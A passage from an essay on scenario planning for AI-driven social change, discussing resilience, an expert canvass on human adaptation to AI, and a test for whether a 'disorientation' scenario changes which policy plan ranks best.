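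Bernardi and colleagues help explain what these faults have in common. They describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They call the capacity to do this resilience. Disorientation damages that capacity because people can't agree on the risk and agencies are too busy to carry out the response, so an automatic payment system is much easier to build before the shock than in year six. Faster rule-making, another candidate measure, would speed up the cycle, but without a notice period for each new rule, it would also let parliament reverse itself more often.

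Some newer proposals haven't been tested this way. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) gives the overall results of the expert canvass quoted in the first section. Of the 386 respondents, who weren't a random sample, 45 per cent expected people to be little or not at all resilient once AI plays a much larger role. The respondents wanted institutions to lead, with measures such as safety audits, treaties and standard marks for AI-generated content. These may be good ideas, but most of them assume that institutions work and, in the case of content marks, that the public broadly trusts whoever issues them.

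### When to drop the category

People lose interest in scenarios that don't affect decisions. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a city water utility whose planners wrote a diverse set of scenarios that most operational managers didn't know how to use. When someone proposed another round ten years later, few people were interested. A chemical company did better by testing its supply-chain strategy against four scenarios. About three years later, projects that worked in most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one.

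To test whether the disorientation category matters, a planner can rank the plans with and without it, using every set of numbers she considers reasonable. If the ranking never changes, she should drop the category. In the decision table, the ranking would stay the same if forecasters settled on a 5 per cent chance of disorientation. Plan A would then win by 86.5 to 81.9, and it also wins when disorientation is counted as flourishing or catastrophe. The ranking would also stay the same for someone who values catastrophe at −10,000 and is sure that adaptation makes catastrophe more likely.

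A redesigned policy should count as a separate plan in this comparison. For example, a government might fund wage insurance in any case, and in a calm country it might sensibly save money by covering only jobs lost to AI. If it decides to cover every lost job because of Shifting Ground, the category has changed a choice.

The planner should write down the test before she runs it, because people who have spent months on a scenario won't want to drop it. A scenario that fails can stay on file, so that if its forecast probability later rises from 5 to 25 per cent, she can rerun the comparison in an afternoon.
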